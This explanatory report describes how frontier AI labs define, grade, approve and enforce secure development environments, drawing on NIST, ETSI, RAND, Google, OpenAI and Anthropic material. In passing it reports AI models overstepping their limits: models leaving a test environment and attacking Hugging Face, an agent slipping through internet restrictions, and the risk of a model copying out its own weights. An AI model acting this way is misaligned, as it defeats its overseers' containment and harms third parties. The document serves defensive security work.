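# Approved development environments at frontier AI labs: what they require and how they are enforced

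## What the rule requires and what it protects

An approved development environment is a set of computers, networks, accounts and workstations that an organisation has authorised for a stated kind of AI model development. A frontier AI lab, meaning a company whose models match or exceed the most capable of their time, can require its staff to train, adjust and test models only in such environments. The rule mainly protects a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. They are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy can run or retrain the model without the lab's consent or knowledge.

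Under the definition, authorisation covers a stated kind of work, so a lab that approves a cluster (a group of linked machines) for small experiments on public data has not approved it for training its next flagship model. Who owns the hardware does not matter, so an approved environment can include processors in a rented data centre, while a machine under a researcher's desk at headquarters may fall outside it.

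The rule has three requirements. The location requirement specifies where jobs may run. A job, or workload, is anything that runs on the lab's computers, from a ten-minute experiment to a training run of several months. The access requirement specifies which workstations, networks and accounts people may use to reach those jobs. The transfer requirement specifies what code and data may enter or leave the environment. A researcher can meet one requirement and breach another. For example, someone who starts a run on the right cluster from a personal laptop meets the location requirement but breaches the access requirement. Someone who works from an approved workstation but copies the results to a private drive breaches only the transfer requirement.

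### Stages of development and the assets they produce

Developers usually start training a large language model with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large dataset. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset to teach the model a skill or a style of answering. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the training software adjusts the model's weights according to the score each attempt gets. Evaluation measures what the model can do and how safely it behaves. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the American research organisation RAND, includes a flow chart showing that developers go back and forth between these stages.

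During RL and evaluation, the model produces output (inference) and often runs code or uses software tools, long before the lab releases it. The same environment therefore has to protect the model's weights from theft and restrict what the model can do.

During training, the software periodically saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights. These accumulate, and an early one can be more hazardous than the released model because, if it predates safety training, it may answer requests that the finished product refuses. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists weights, pipelines (the chains of programs that turn data into a trained model) and reward models among the items developers should store securely. A reward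 model scores the main model's output during training, and the paper recommends keeping it apart from other models and the data. Anyone who can alter the reward model can change what the main model learns.

Research methods are harder to protect than weights because a valuable idea may take up only a few lines of code, and an employee can remember it. Training data may include licensed material or personal records, and a model trained on such data inherits some of its sensitivity. Booth and colleagues therefore advise developers to track which models were trained on sensitive data and to decide whether to limit access to those models to people who have access to the data.

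Labs worry about tampering as well as theft. An attacker can stop a model from behaving as intended by adding corrupted examples to its training set or editing its weights directly. Such changes are hard to find afterwards. Developers can trace ordinary source code version by version, but the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and the record of how each piece of data shaped them is incomplete.

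### Outsiders, insiders and the models themselves

Outside attackers range from lone criminals to state intelligence services, and RAND's five Security Levels rank labs by the strongest attacker they could probably stop. Insiders already have valid accounts. A few may steal or sabotage, but many more will take shortcuts, such as moving a dataset to a faster machine elsewhere. NIST's practices cover both kinds of insider because they call for protection against internal and external threats, and against accidental and intentional changes to code and data. On its own, a rule about approved environments works best on careless insiders, who will usually follow a clear instruction, but a thief with a valid account will ignore it unless technical controls enforce it.

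Models that can write and run code are a newer source of danger because they may take actions that nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left the environment in which the company was testing them. The published baselines cover this danger only briefly. Booth and colleagues list poisoned training data, supply chain attacks, theft of weights and misconfigured data pipelines among the threats that developers should model, but they don't list AI systems that work around their operators' limits. They do suggest checking that no model makes significant security decisions in a critical path without a human in the loop. Sotiropoulos, in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, comes closer to describing the danger with the term "excessive agency", which refers to a system that can decide or act beyond its intended scope.

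A model under test, unlike an outsider, is already inside the environment, so the location requirement does not contain it. For that, the lab depends on the transfer requirement and on whatever limits it has set inside the environment.

### Where the rule is written down

Much of the public wording comes from general software security standards. One is NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a catalogue of recommended practices for any organisation that writes software. Its practice PO.5 covers development environments. NIST's December draft, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), lists two tasks under PO.5: separating and protecting each environment (PO.5.1), and securing the "endpoints", the machines on which designers, developers and testers work (PO.5.2).

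The examples under those tasks fit the three requirements well. For location, NIST suggests dividing the network to separate development systems from one another and from production systems, which serve customers. For access, it suggests multi-factor authentication and separate machines for development and for everything else. For transfer, it suggests tightly restricting connections into and out of each environment and limiting internet access to what the work needs.

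NIST leaves almost everything else to the organisation. It specifies outcomes rather than methods, and it calls its examples notional and requires none of them. Each organisation also defines for itself what counts as "sensitive data" and where one environment ends and the next begins. Two labs could both follow PO.5 in good faith, one with a physically separate network and the other with access rules on a shared one, even though these would be very different targets for an attacker.

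The plainest form of the rule is in SP 800-218A, the AI supplement by Booth and colleagues, which says developers should consider requiring that "all AI model development" happen "within organization-approved environments only". Development here includes sourcing data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating models, and building them into other software, but not running a finished product for customers. The supplement classes the rule as a consideration, which organisations should think about carrying out, and not as a stronger recommendation, which they should carry out. Organisations may adapt or omit items of either class based on their own assessment of risk.

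Under PO.5.1, NIST makes it a full recommendation that developers keep sensitive data only in approved locations within approved environments, which is firmer than its guidance on confining work. The supplement also adds a task to SSDF 1.1, PO.5.3, under which organisations continuously monitor development environments and raise an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold they choose.

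European wording appears stronger. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), states that developers "shall" create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, and that technical controls shall enforce separation and least privilege (giving each person or program only the access its task needs). Training data from non-public sources shall be present only in the training and development environments. These sentences come unchanged from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which was written as the basis for a global standard. The UK code is voluntary, and "shall" in it marks a requirement for those who choose to follow it.

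Yet the ETSI provision and the NIST consideration differ on whether models may be developed outside dedicated environments. ETSI requires that such environments exist and that non-public training data stay inside them, but it does not forbid model development elsewhere. The word "only" in NIST's suggestion rules this out for any organisation that adopts it. A lab can therefore satisfy ETSI's mandatory-sounding text and still let its staff train models on outside machines, provided that the data is public and the lab meets the standard's other provisions.

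Sotiropoulos explains that the British drafters were concerned that, without separation, sensitive data and production-quality models may leak through development or research work, or someone may put an untested model into service. He suggests the same measures for a company that builds a large language model as for a smaller firm with a fraud detector: a registry of model versions that only authorised staff can open, anonymised or synthetic data in development, and an automated pipeline that moves tested models into production after approval. These measures suit a business whose valuable systems are in service. At a frontier lab, however, the most valuable model may be an unreleased one on the research cluster, and separating research from production does little to protect it unless the research side has strong protection of its own.

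Control MT.TES-2 in RAND's guidance is to segment and isolate training environments. RAND links it to model theft, misconfiguration and weaknesses in the supply chain of outside software. Isolation reduces unauthorised access and limits the damage that one compromised component can do to a training run. Another control, MT.ACG-2, restricts access to model repositories and training environments by role. RAND leaves each organisation to decide how to isolate its environments and how completely. It ranks isolation second among its five controls for the training stage, behind anonymising and minimising data. The ranking is based on weighted lists of general threats, and RAND presents it as a starting point, so a lab most worried about theft of its weights could reasonably put isolation first.

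These texts rely more on expert judgement than on measurement. Booth and colleagues drew on earlier NIST guidance, public comments and a January 2024 workshop. An outline from NIST (2026) includes a planned report, 8605C, with more specific guidance on security controls for AI developers. Some governments already set binding rules for their own agencies. The Australian Government's *Statement 21* requires agencies to secure the infrastructure on which they train, validate and test models, with controls that depend on the security classification of the data.

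### Four test cases

In the clearest case, a pretraining run on the lab's own cluster, all three requirements apply even though the lab owns the machines. The lab must have approved the cluster for work of this sensitivity, and the engineers who start and watch the run must do so from approved workstations. The run also brings in data and outside software and sends checkpoints to storage, so the transfer requirement applies throughout. RAND warns that training depends on frameworks such as PyTorch and on package managers such as Conda, which fetch code that other people wrote, and that careless handling of this code, or unsecured storage, can expose the model. The rule protects the weights, which grow more valuable as the run proceeds, as well as the training recipe, the dataset and the integrity of the finished model.

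Suppose next that a researcher tests an idea by fine-tuning an open-weight model, which anyone may download, on processors she rents privately. The lab's own weights are not at risk. She still breaches the location requirement in NIST's suggested rule, because fine-tuning counts as model development regardless of who trained the original model. Under ETSI's wording, she may not breach anything if her data is public. The risk to the lab depends on which research assets she takes with her, such as an unpublished training method or internal code. If that code contains a password or access key, a leak could let a stranger into the lab's systems, and the lab's monitoring would not cover the rented machine.

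Bringing the result back also creates a risk. Booth and colleagues warn that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly, which could allow code to run undetected, and Sotiropoulos recommends testing third-party models for attacks hidden in the file format. A researcher could fairly argue that if she uses a published method, a public model and public data, a ban deprives the lab of an experiment and protects very little. But the lab cannot know that all three are public unless it has some record of the work. A lightly guarded environment approved by the lab for such work would address most of the concern.

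A contractor who fine-tunes the lab's model in the contractor's own cloud poses a harder problem. The location requirement does not rule this out, since an organisation can authorise machines it does not own. But the weights have to cross the lab's boundary, and then the contractor's staff and the cloud provider's administrators become insiders whom the lab did not hire and may be unable to monitor. The access requirement also covers the contractor's workstations. The lab also puts at risk any private data it supplies for the fine-tuning.

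ETSI requires a due diligence assessment of outside providers and says that developers should ensure those providers follow the standard. Cloud contracts should also support compliance. NIST advises cloud customers to agree in writing which party is responsible for each practice and how the provider will attest that it has done its part. A contract lets the lab hold someone responsible after a leak, but it cannot recover the leaked weights. Alternatively, the lab can keep the weights in its own environment. Booth and colleagues recommend permitting only indirect access to weights, which a lab can do here by letting the contractor submit data and instructions to a tuning service inside that environment. The contractor then receives results but never holds the weights file.

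In the last case, an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, starts a fine-tuning job inside the cluster. The job runs on approved machines, so it meets the location requirement. The access requirement is hard to apply because it concerns people and their workstations. The agent has no workstation, and it may be using the account of the engineer who gave it the task. If so, it can reach whatever the engineer can reach, and the logs will record its actions under her name.

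The existing texts partly address this problem. NIST's least-privilege task for code covers tools and services as well as personnel, and ETSI requires developers to assess the risk of the permissions an AI system holds on other systems and to grant only those it needs to function. A lab that follows them would give the agent its own identity and allow it to start jobs of a certain size on certain models, but not to read weights directly or approve its own requests. The transfer requirement still governs any outside code the agent fetches and anything it tries to send out. The weights within the agent's reach and the lab's computing time are at risk. So is the new model, because an agent that picks the data or the scoring for a fine-tuning job shapes how another model will behave. An approved location doesn't protect against that, so the lab has to rely on the agent's permissions and on someone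 checking the job.

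## How environments are graded and who approves them

Before a job starts, someone at the lab has to decide which environment is secure enough for it, based on how capable the model is and what the job will let it do. The approver then names a permitted environment, attaches conditions, and sets a date or event after which the approval lapses. No frontier lab has published this procedure in full, but Google and OpenAI have each published parts of it.

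Suppose a team wants to run reinforcement learning on programming tasks with a new model. The previous model could find serious flaws in software, so the approver assumes the new one can too. The job will also run code that the model writes. The approver might require a cluster with no internet connection and monitoring throughout, and limit the approval to two weeks or until the next capability test, whichever comes first. If another team only wants the same model to summarise documents, without any tools, the approver could relax the limits on what the model can reach, but the weights would need the same protection from theft.

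Approvals need an end date because both the model and the environment change. A model that can't break into other computers at the start of a training run may be able to by the end. Engineers also add services and open new connections after the approver has reviewed the environment.

### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five Security Levels by the attackers a lab could probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack whatever target is easiest. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations, and SL5 covers those organisations' top-priority operations.

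RAND also listed example measures for each level. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes RAND's caveat that these measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Google adopts only the goals and principles of each level. Two labs could therefore claim the same level with quite different controls, as they could with NIST's practices.

RAND's scale measures resistance to people who want to steal weights. Google also uses it for the risk that a model copies its own weights out of the lab, while acknowledging that RAND did not design it for that purpose. A high grade does not show that a sandbox will contain a model that is good at finding software flaws.

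### Google's levels in 2024 and 2026

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google DeepMind published in May 2024, used its own five-level scale and gave rough equivalents on RAND's scale.

| Level in the 2024 version | Main measures | Rough RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Ordinary company controls, such as multi-factor authentication, basic access limits and test attacks | None |
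| 1: Controlled access | Limited access to the weights of the most valuable models; locked-down checkpoint storage; provenance records that nobody can forge; separation of development models from production | 3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach weights alone, apart from exceptions for business need | 3 to 4 |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Staff reach models only through hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging | 4 |
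| 4: Advanced protection | People generally cannot reach weights, even jointly; dedicated machines and confidential-computing chips handle them | 5 |

Each step up the scale requires less trust in the lab's own staff. At level 2, members of the core research team can still open the weights on their own, so one dishonest member, or a thief with that member's account, could copy them. Level 3 keeps this access but makes the workstation harder to take over and records more of what happens on it. Level 4 removes the access by using confidential-computing chips, which shield data during processing from the rest of the machine, including its administrators. Researchers would have to study a model through approved software instead of opening a checkpoint file themselves.

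Google said it might apply these measures, but put off deciding which capabilities would require which level. By version 3.1, in April 2026, it had replaced the table with RAND's levels and one addition, Security Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to the SL2 baseline. Google's examples include background checks for staff with sensitive access, a dedicated insider-risk team, checks of training data for tampering, sandboxes for untrusted inputs, and a 24-hour incident response team.

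Version 3.1 also links security levels to Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Google recommends Security Level 2+ (SL2+) for models that could substantially help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, high-impact cyber attacks, or large-scale manipulation. It recommends SL3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 once a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. The framework does not recommend SL5 for any threshold.

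Google recommends a surprisingly low security level for models that greatly assist cyber attacks. The level is meant to stop attackers without state backing, although Google accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model. It argues that society could respond to a theft with automated defences and other adaptations, so the benefit of stronger security would not justify the harm to innovation. That argument depends on defenders adapting before the thief uses the stolen model.

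Another difficulty is that Google assesses a model's capabilities after the model has already trained in some environment. It does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, and smaller checks on later versions when a round of post-training (the training that follows pretraining) ends. Google tries to allow for this delay with alert thresholds, which should flag a dangerous capability before the model reaches it, and it applies some safeguards early. Whoever approves a training environment still has to rely on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

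### Security that matches other labs

Under version 3.1, Google accepts the security of a model's weights if it meets the recommended level, but Google can also accept a lower level that it judges adequate. It may do so because the security matches or exceeds what others apply to models with similar capabilities or risks, or because it decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

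For a model that has reached one of the misuse thresholds, Google requires deployment safeguards, such as refusal training and user monitoring, only before external release. While the model stays inside the company, the security test is the main condition for continuing to develop it.

Google argues that one lab's precautions achieve little if others do not take them. If a rival guards an equally capable model poorly, a thief can steal that one instead, and Google's extra security will have brought the public little benefit. This argument is convincing when anyone can already download a model of equal ability, but weaker when the rival's weights are still secret, because a thief may fail to get them or may want both models. A rival's poor security also does nothing to limit the harm from a Google model that gets out by its own actions.

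Google needs to pass only one of the two tests, so a rival's weak security can lower the standard Google has to meet, but a rival's strong security cannot raise it. If every lab adopted the same wording, they could all stay at SL2 with models that called for SL3, and each could pass by citing the others' security. Google does not specify which rival models count, or how it would find out how well other companies protect them. In effect, Google can set aside the recommended levels on its own judgement, although it says its actual security may commonly exceed them.

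OpenAI has a narrower provision of this kind. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk does not increase. Outsiders have some chance of checking whether OpenAI had grounds for the change, because they can observe a release, though they usually cannot observe how a rival stores its weights.

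### How OpenAI sorted its jobs in August 2026

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework grades models by two capability thresholds, High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and that Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Models at either threshold need sufficient safeguards before release, but Critical models also need them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. The Critical threshold therefore most directly affects the choice of development environment.

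For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. It had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

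Without waiting for firm proof, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, tighter limits on networks and tools, and stronger protection for weights. OpenAI had also paused some work right after the July incident, in which its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. That earlier pause covered frontier model inference on its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet.

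According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then restored a more limited and secure way to execute code. Next, it reviewed each paused job to decide whether it could safely resume. Some jobs restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes. On 18 August, a significant number were still waiting for engineers to move them into environments that met the new requirements.

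By that date, OpenAI required its strictest security safeguards for any job that involved Astra or a specialised cyber model, and for all other cyber-related work. A weaker model in a hacking test therefore needed the same protection as Astra on an ordinary task. This rule is easy to apply because nobody has to estimate the danger of each combination of model and task, but it also applies to jobs that pose little risk.

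OpenAI set a different threshold for monitoring, which it required for all RL training and evaluations that involved tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. A Sol-level model learning to use office software would therefore need monitoring but not necessarily the strictest security. An approval under these rules has to list the conditions for each control separately, because one overall grade would not show these differences.

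Google thus recommends its lowest listed level for cyber capability, while OpenAI applied its highest. This is partly because Google's levels mainly concern theft of the weights, whereas OpenAI was responding to an incident in which models had acted without permission. In a September account of its preparations for Astra, OpenAI treated unauthorised actions by the model as a risk of internal development as well as of release.

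The August announcements do not rate the strictest safeguards on RAND's scale or list the criteria a paused job had to meet to restart, so an outsider cannot tell whether a job restarted because its environment had improved or because the reviewers accepted more risk. OpenAI also promised to give outside testers "recommended security controls" for higher-risk work, which is weaker than the requirement it set for its own staff.

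Besides having a review date, an approval has to lapse when someone discovers that the environment does not work as the approver believed. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, recounts from press reports that OpenAI paused training on its most capable models in September after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A review date would not have caught this. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company was resuming frontier training with offline environments whose boundaries it had tested with its strongest models.

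### Who can approve a job and who can refuse

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group cannot stop a project if leadership disagrees. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decision.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for a stricter arrangement, in which developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

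Several senior managers would review the document, and each could veto the run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run would also be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. OpenAI had begun to put these proposals into practice and expected to revise them.

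A veto lets the head of safety stop the run alone, which the Safety Advisory Group cannot do. But all the reviewers are executives of the company that wants the model. thezvi, who has long favoured many veto points, would also give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. Technical staff may know about a weakness in the cluster that executives' summaries leave out, although each added veto also lets one more person delay harmless work.

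The September proposals apply to RL training, not to the use of models inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out. In November, OpenAI described a broader process in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model moves from research in sandboxes to practical use by employees and then to external release, and it needs a safety review before each move. Approval at the research stage depends heavily on containment because OpenAI does not yet know how well the model will behave. The company says its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, but it does not promise that either body will see every case.

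OpenAI covers its legal duties, including those under the European Union's AI Act, in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It says OpenAI will keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. Google is less specific about who decides on releases. Version 3.1 of its framework assigns those decisions to "the appropriate governance function" without naming its members.

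The labs grant all these approvals internally. When OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August, it informed the administration voluntarily, a White House official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

### When an environment falls short

A grade has little effect unless there are consequences when the available environment does not meet it. In the 2024 version of its framework, Google said that if a model reached a warning threshold before the right safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or add other protocols such as more precise tests. The second option allowed work to continue. OpenAI's rule for Critical models leads more directly to a pause, and in August the company stopped work that fell short.

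Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter security standards for more capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had also committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that commitment when it updated the policy in February 2026, Axios reported. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but its managers now have to decide case by case, and a delay may be expensive.

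### Exceptions and compensating controls

An exception is permission to run a job in an environment that does not meet the grade the job requires. The approver may ask for a compensating control, which is a substitute safeguard against the same risk. For instance, a team may need an old testing tool that does not work inside the required sandbox. The lab could let the team use it on a single machine with no network connection, a weaker model and no sensitive data, then erase the machine afterwards. Extra logging would be a poor substitute because it would record an escape but not prevent it.

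Google's 2024 table allowed exceptions to its lockdown of solo access "on the basis of business need", but did not specify who would grant them, for how long, or with what substitute safeguards. Business need is also a weak test on its own, because almost any project at a company can meet it and it does not address whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, which could have the same effect as granting an exception. A safer arrangement would give the decision to someone who is not responsible for the project's deadline, and would record the reason for each exception, the substitute safeguard and the end date.

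Temporary exceptions can become permanent without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose a team gets two weeks of internet access because the lab's internal store of approved software lacks some packages it needs. Other teams copy the team's settings. Since everyone can now get the packages, there is little pressure to add them to the internal store. When the two weeks end, the approver sees that nothing has gone wrong and that several projects would now stop without the access, so the approver renews the exception. After a few renewals, new staff learn it as the normal way to work.

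Two weeks without a known incident is weak evidence that an exception is safe, because a serious breach may be rare or may go unnoticed. A lab can help keep temporary exceptions from becoming permanent by having software close the connection on the end date, so that keeping it open requires a new decision. It can also send renewals to a different approver and make a named person responsible for fixing the problem that led to the exception. Labs can also give teams fewer reasons to request exceptions. In August, OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first, which weakened one of the more persuasive arguments for letting a job run outside them.

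## From a researcher's login to an approved training run

An approval names the environment in which a job may run, but several systems can still stop a researcher from running it there. Suppose she wants to fine-tune a checkpoint of an unreleased model on 20,000 examples of repaired code. She has to log in, get access to the checkpoint, submit the job and save the result.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is the fullest public description of the route from login to training run. It outlines the supercomputers on which the company trained its models in June 2024, though OpenAI has since changed parts of the design. It lists components and does not follow a single job, but the components fit together in the usual order for a cluster of this kind.

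### Logging in

The lab can first check whether she is using a managed device, a computer that the lab configures and can inspect remotely. OpenAI's outline does not cover researchers' computers, but Anthropic described its rules for them in a May 2025 report on ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. The company buys hardware from a restricted list of vendors, controls how laptops are set up, monitors their condition and decides which devices may connect. A personal laptop would fail the device check. Anthropic also uses binary allowlisting, which lets a laptop run only programs on an approved list. It claims only that the allowlist and its detection software together block less sophisticated malware.

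The next check confirms the researcher's identity. In 2024 OpenAI used Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing accounts and logins, which can require more proof of identity when a session looks risky and flag unusual logins. An attempt from a country where the researcher has never worked might trigger both. Anthropic requires hardware keys, small devices that a user must have in hand, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. At OpenAI, the researcher then reached the research environment through a virtual private network, an encrypted connection that keeps the cluster off the open internet.

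An intruder who gets past these checks can do whatever the researcher's account allows. OpenAI managed its jobs with Kubernetes, a program for running work across many machines, which takes commands through an interface called the API server. Tailscale's *Secure your AI training cluster* warns that an attacker with access to this server could copy weights, mine cryptocurrency on the lab's processors or disrupt a training run that takes days. Tailscale has a commercial interest in this warning because it sells a product that hides the server from the internet, but the damage it describes follows from what the server controls.

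### Getting access to the checkpoint

Her login should not be enough to open the checkpoint. Under role-based access control, administrators attach permissions to roles, such as reading one project's checkpoints, and give people the roles their work requires. In 2024, OpenAI's staff requested roles through AccessManager, an internal service the company had built, which sent each request to the approvers named in its policies. Policies could be strict or loose depending on what the role gave access to, and roles for storage that held model weights required approval from more than one person.

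A researcher who does not know which role she needs will tend to ask for a broad one. An overly broad role is easy to miss because her job runs normally, even if she can also read forty other checkpoints. OpenAI connected GPT-4 to AccessManager so the model could suggest a narrower role for the resource she was looking for. People still made and approved the requests, so a bad suggestion could not grant access by itself.

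The approver should check that the job needs this checkpoint, that read access is enough, and that the planned environment has the right grade for the model. If the researcher asks for every checkpoint from the last six months "for debugging", the approver should refuse or ask her to choose one. An approver who consents to every request mostly just adds delay. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the share of requests that approvers reject, which would be some evidence of how carefully approvers read them.

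Grants for sensitive resources in AccessManager expired after a set time unless someone renewed them. If an attacker takes over the researcher's account in March, a grant she received in January and no longer uses should already have expired. But expiry does not delete copies someone has already made. A long training run may outlast the grant, so a lab can give the job its own identity, with permission to read that one checkpoint, and let the researcher's personal access expire while the job continues.

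### Anthropic's case for a second person

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposes the two-person rule for every system that labs use to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for it, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic compares the rule to a vault that opens only with two people's keys, and points to similar rules in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance. It argues that even small labs could follow the rule, and suggests that governments make it a condition of their contracts with AI companies.

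The rule makes theft much harder if an attacker has to take over both accounts. If the chance of taking over any given account is one in 100, and the chances are independent, the chance of taking over two particular accounts is one in 10,000. But the attacker may need only the researcher's account, because a plausible request from it could persuade an honest colleague to approve it. The rule therefore works much better if the colleague checks with the researcher directly, or if each request requires something the attacker does not have.

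By May 2025 Anthropic had built that into its system for model weights. An employee who needs access has to use a physical security key, write a justification and get a second party to authorise the request when it is made. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic describes this control only for weights, which is narrower than its 2023 proposal. It also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its next tasks, so at least some work was still bypassing them.

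Anthropic did not promise that ASL-3 would stop the employees who use this system. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the definitions from the company's policy. Insiders are "basic" if they have no access to systems that process weights, and "sophisticated" if they have permanent access or can request temporary access. Anthropic put the second group outside the scope of the standard. The word "sophisticated" is misleading, since an ordinary researcher with no skill in espionage would qualify. Two-party approval still hinders such a researcher, who would have to deceive or recruit a colleague. In *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

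### Submitting the job

Once she has access to the checkpoint, the researcher writes a job specification. This file lists the program to run, its container (a package that includes all the software the program depends on), the number of processors, the data, the network connections and the place to save the result. She sends it to the API server, which confirms her identity and checks whether her role allows her to start jobs there. An admission control program then compares the specification with the lab's rules and accepts or refuses the job before anything runs.

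In 2024, OpenAI's admission policies limited network access and what a container could do to its host machine. A typical rule of this kind rejects any container that requests administrator rights on its host. A single job with those rights could read the data and passwords of every other job on the machine, including jobs from other projects. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI also ran containers in gVisor, which adds a layer of isolation between a program and its host.

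Commercial schedulers offer similar checks. NVIDIA's *Security best practices* for its Run:ai scheduler advises administrators to enforce container settings with admission tools. It also advises them to require approval before anyone creates a namespace, a division of the cluster with its own permissions, because a user could otherwise create one where nobody has set up the usual rules.

Admission control can catch only problems visible in the specification, so it cannot detect sabotaged examples planted among the 20,000 code repairs or predict whether the model will become more dangerous during training. OpenAI's outline also does not mention comparing a model's capability with the grade of the environment. A lab could add that check by labelling each checkpoint and cluster with a grade and refusing any job that would load a checkpoint on a cluster whose grade is too low. Researchers should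 not be able to edit these labels, and a fine-tuned checkpoint should inherit its parent's grade until someone reassesses it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes related controls, which the company was building in 2026, to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards than the company requires.

Admission rules don't restrict anyone who can rewrite them. OpenAI kept the configuration of its clusters as code, and more than one person had to approve a change before it took effect. Automated software enforced the expected configuration whenever anyone changed the infrastructure, usually several times a day, so a network route that an engineer opened by hand might be closed again later that day. OpenAI also limited who could create or start the automated pipelines that build its infrastructure, because those pipelines can use secrets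 such as passwords and keys.

Anthropic requires cryptographic signatures on changes to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure. In those repositories, it also names teams responsible for the critical parts and asks for extra reviews of some changes. To save engineers' time, it uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. That is reasonable for a corrected comment in a script, but a person should read every line of a change to the rules that confine Claude itself.

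### Running the job and storing the result

A running job needs its own credentials to read the checkpoint, load the data and download software packages. OpenAI kept such credentials in a key management service, which released them only to authorised users and workloads. This protection is weaker when many jobs share a credential. In its August 2026 technical report on the July incident, OpenAI disclosed that many research workloads had used the same credential for one internal service. If one job leaks a shared credential, an intruder gets the access that all the jobs have. The service's log also records all the jobs under the same name, so investigators need other evidence to tell which job did what. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads in early July.

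A useful log records who submitted the job, who approved their access, the code version, the checkpoint, the dataset, the machines and any later changes. Without it, the lab may be unable to show afterwards that a run was legitimate, or to find the models that a bad dataset affected. In 2024 OpenAI withheld the details of its detection systems. Two years later, its incident report included a plan for a common baseline of monitoring across research environments, covering identities, networks and the commands that control clusters. This suggests that coverage had varied between environments.

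Anthropic does not yet have complete records either. In its October 2026 safety roadmap, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by employees or AI systems. Someone must also have the authority to act on what is found in the records. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

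When the job finishes, it saves a new checkpoint. This contains nearly everything the original model had learned, so it needs at least the same protection. OpenAI's storage for research weights had a private connection to the research environment and required both authentication and authorisation. The lab should block the job from saving the checkpoint outside protected storage, because the approvals that protected the original would not cover a copy in an ordinary shared folder.

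RAND recommends keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices, and verifying the weights with hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short value computed from a file that changes if even one weight is altered. RAND also recommends a central inventory of models, but only for those in production. A frontier lab needs to list its research checkpoints as well.

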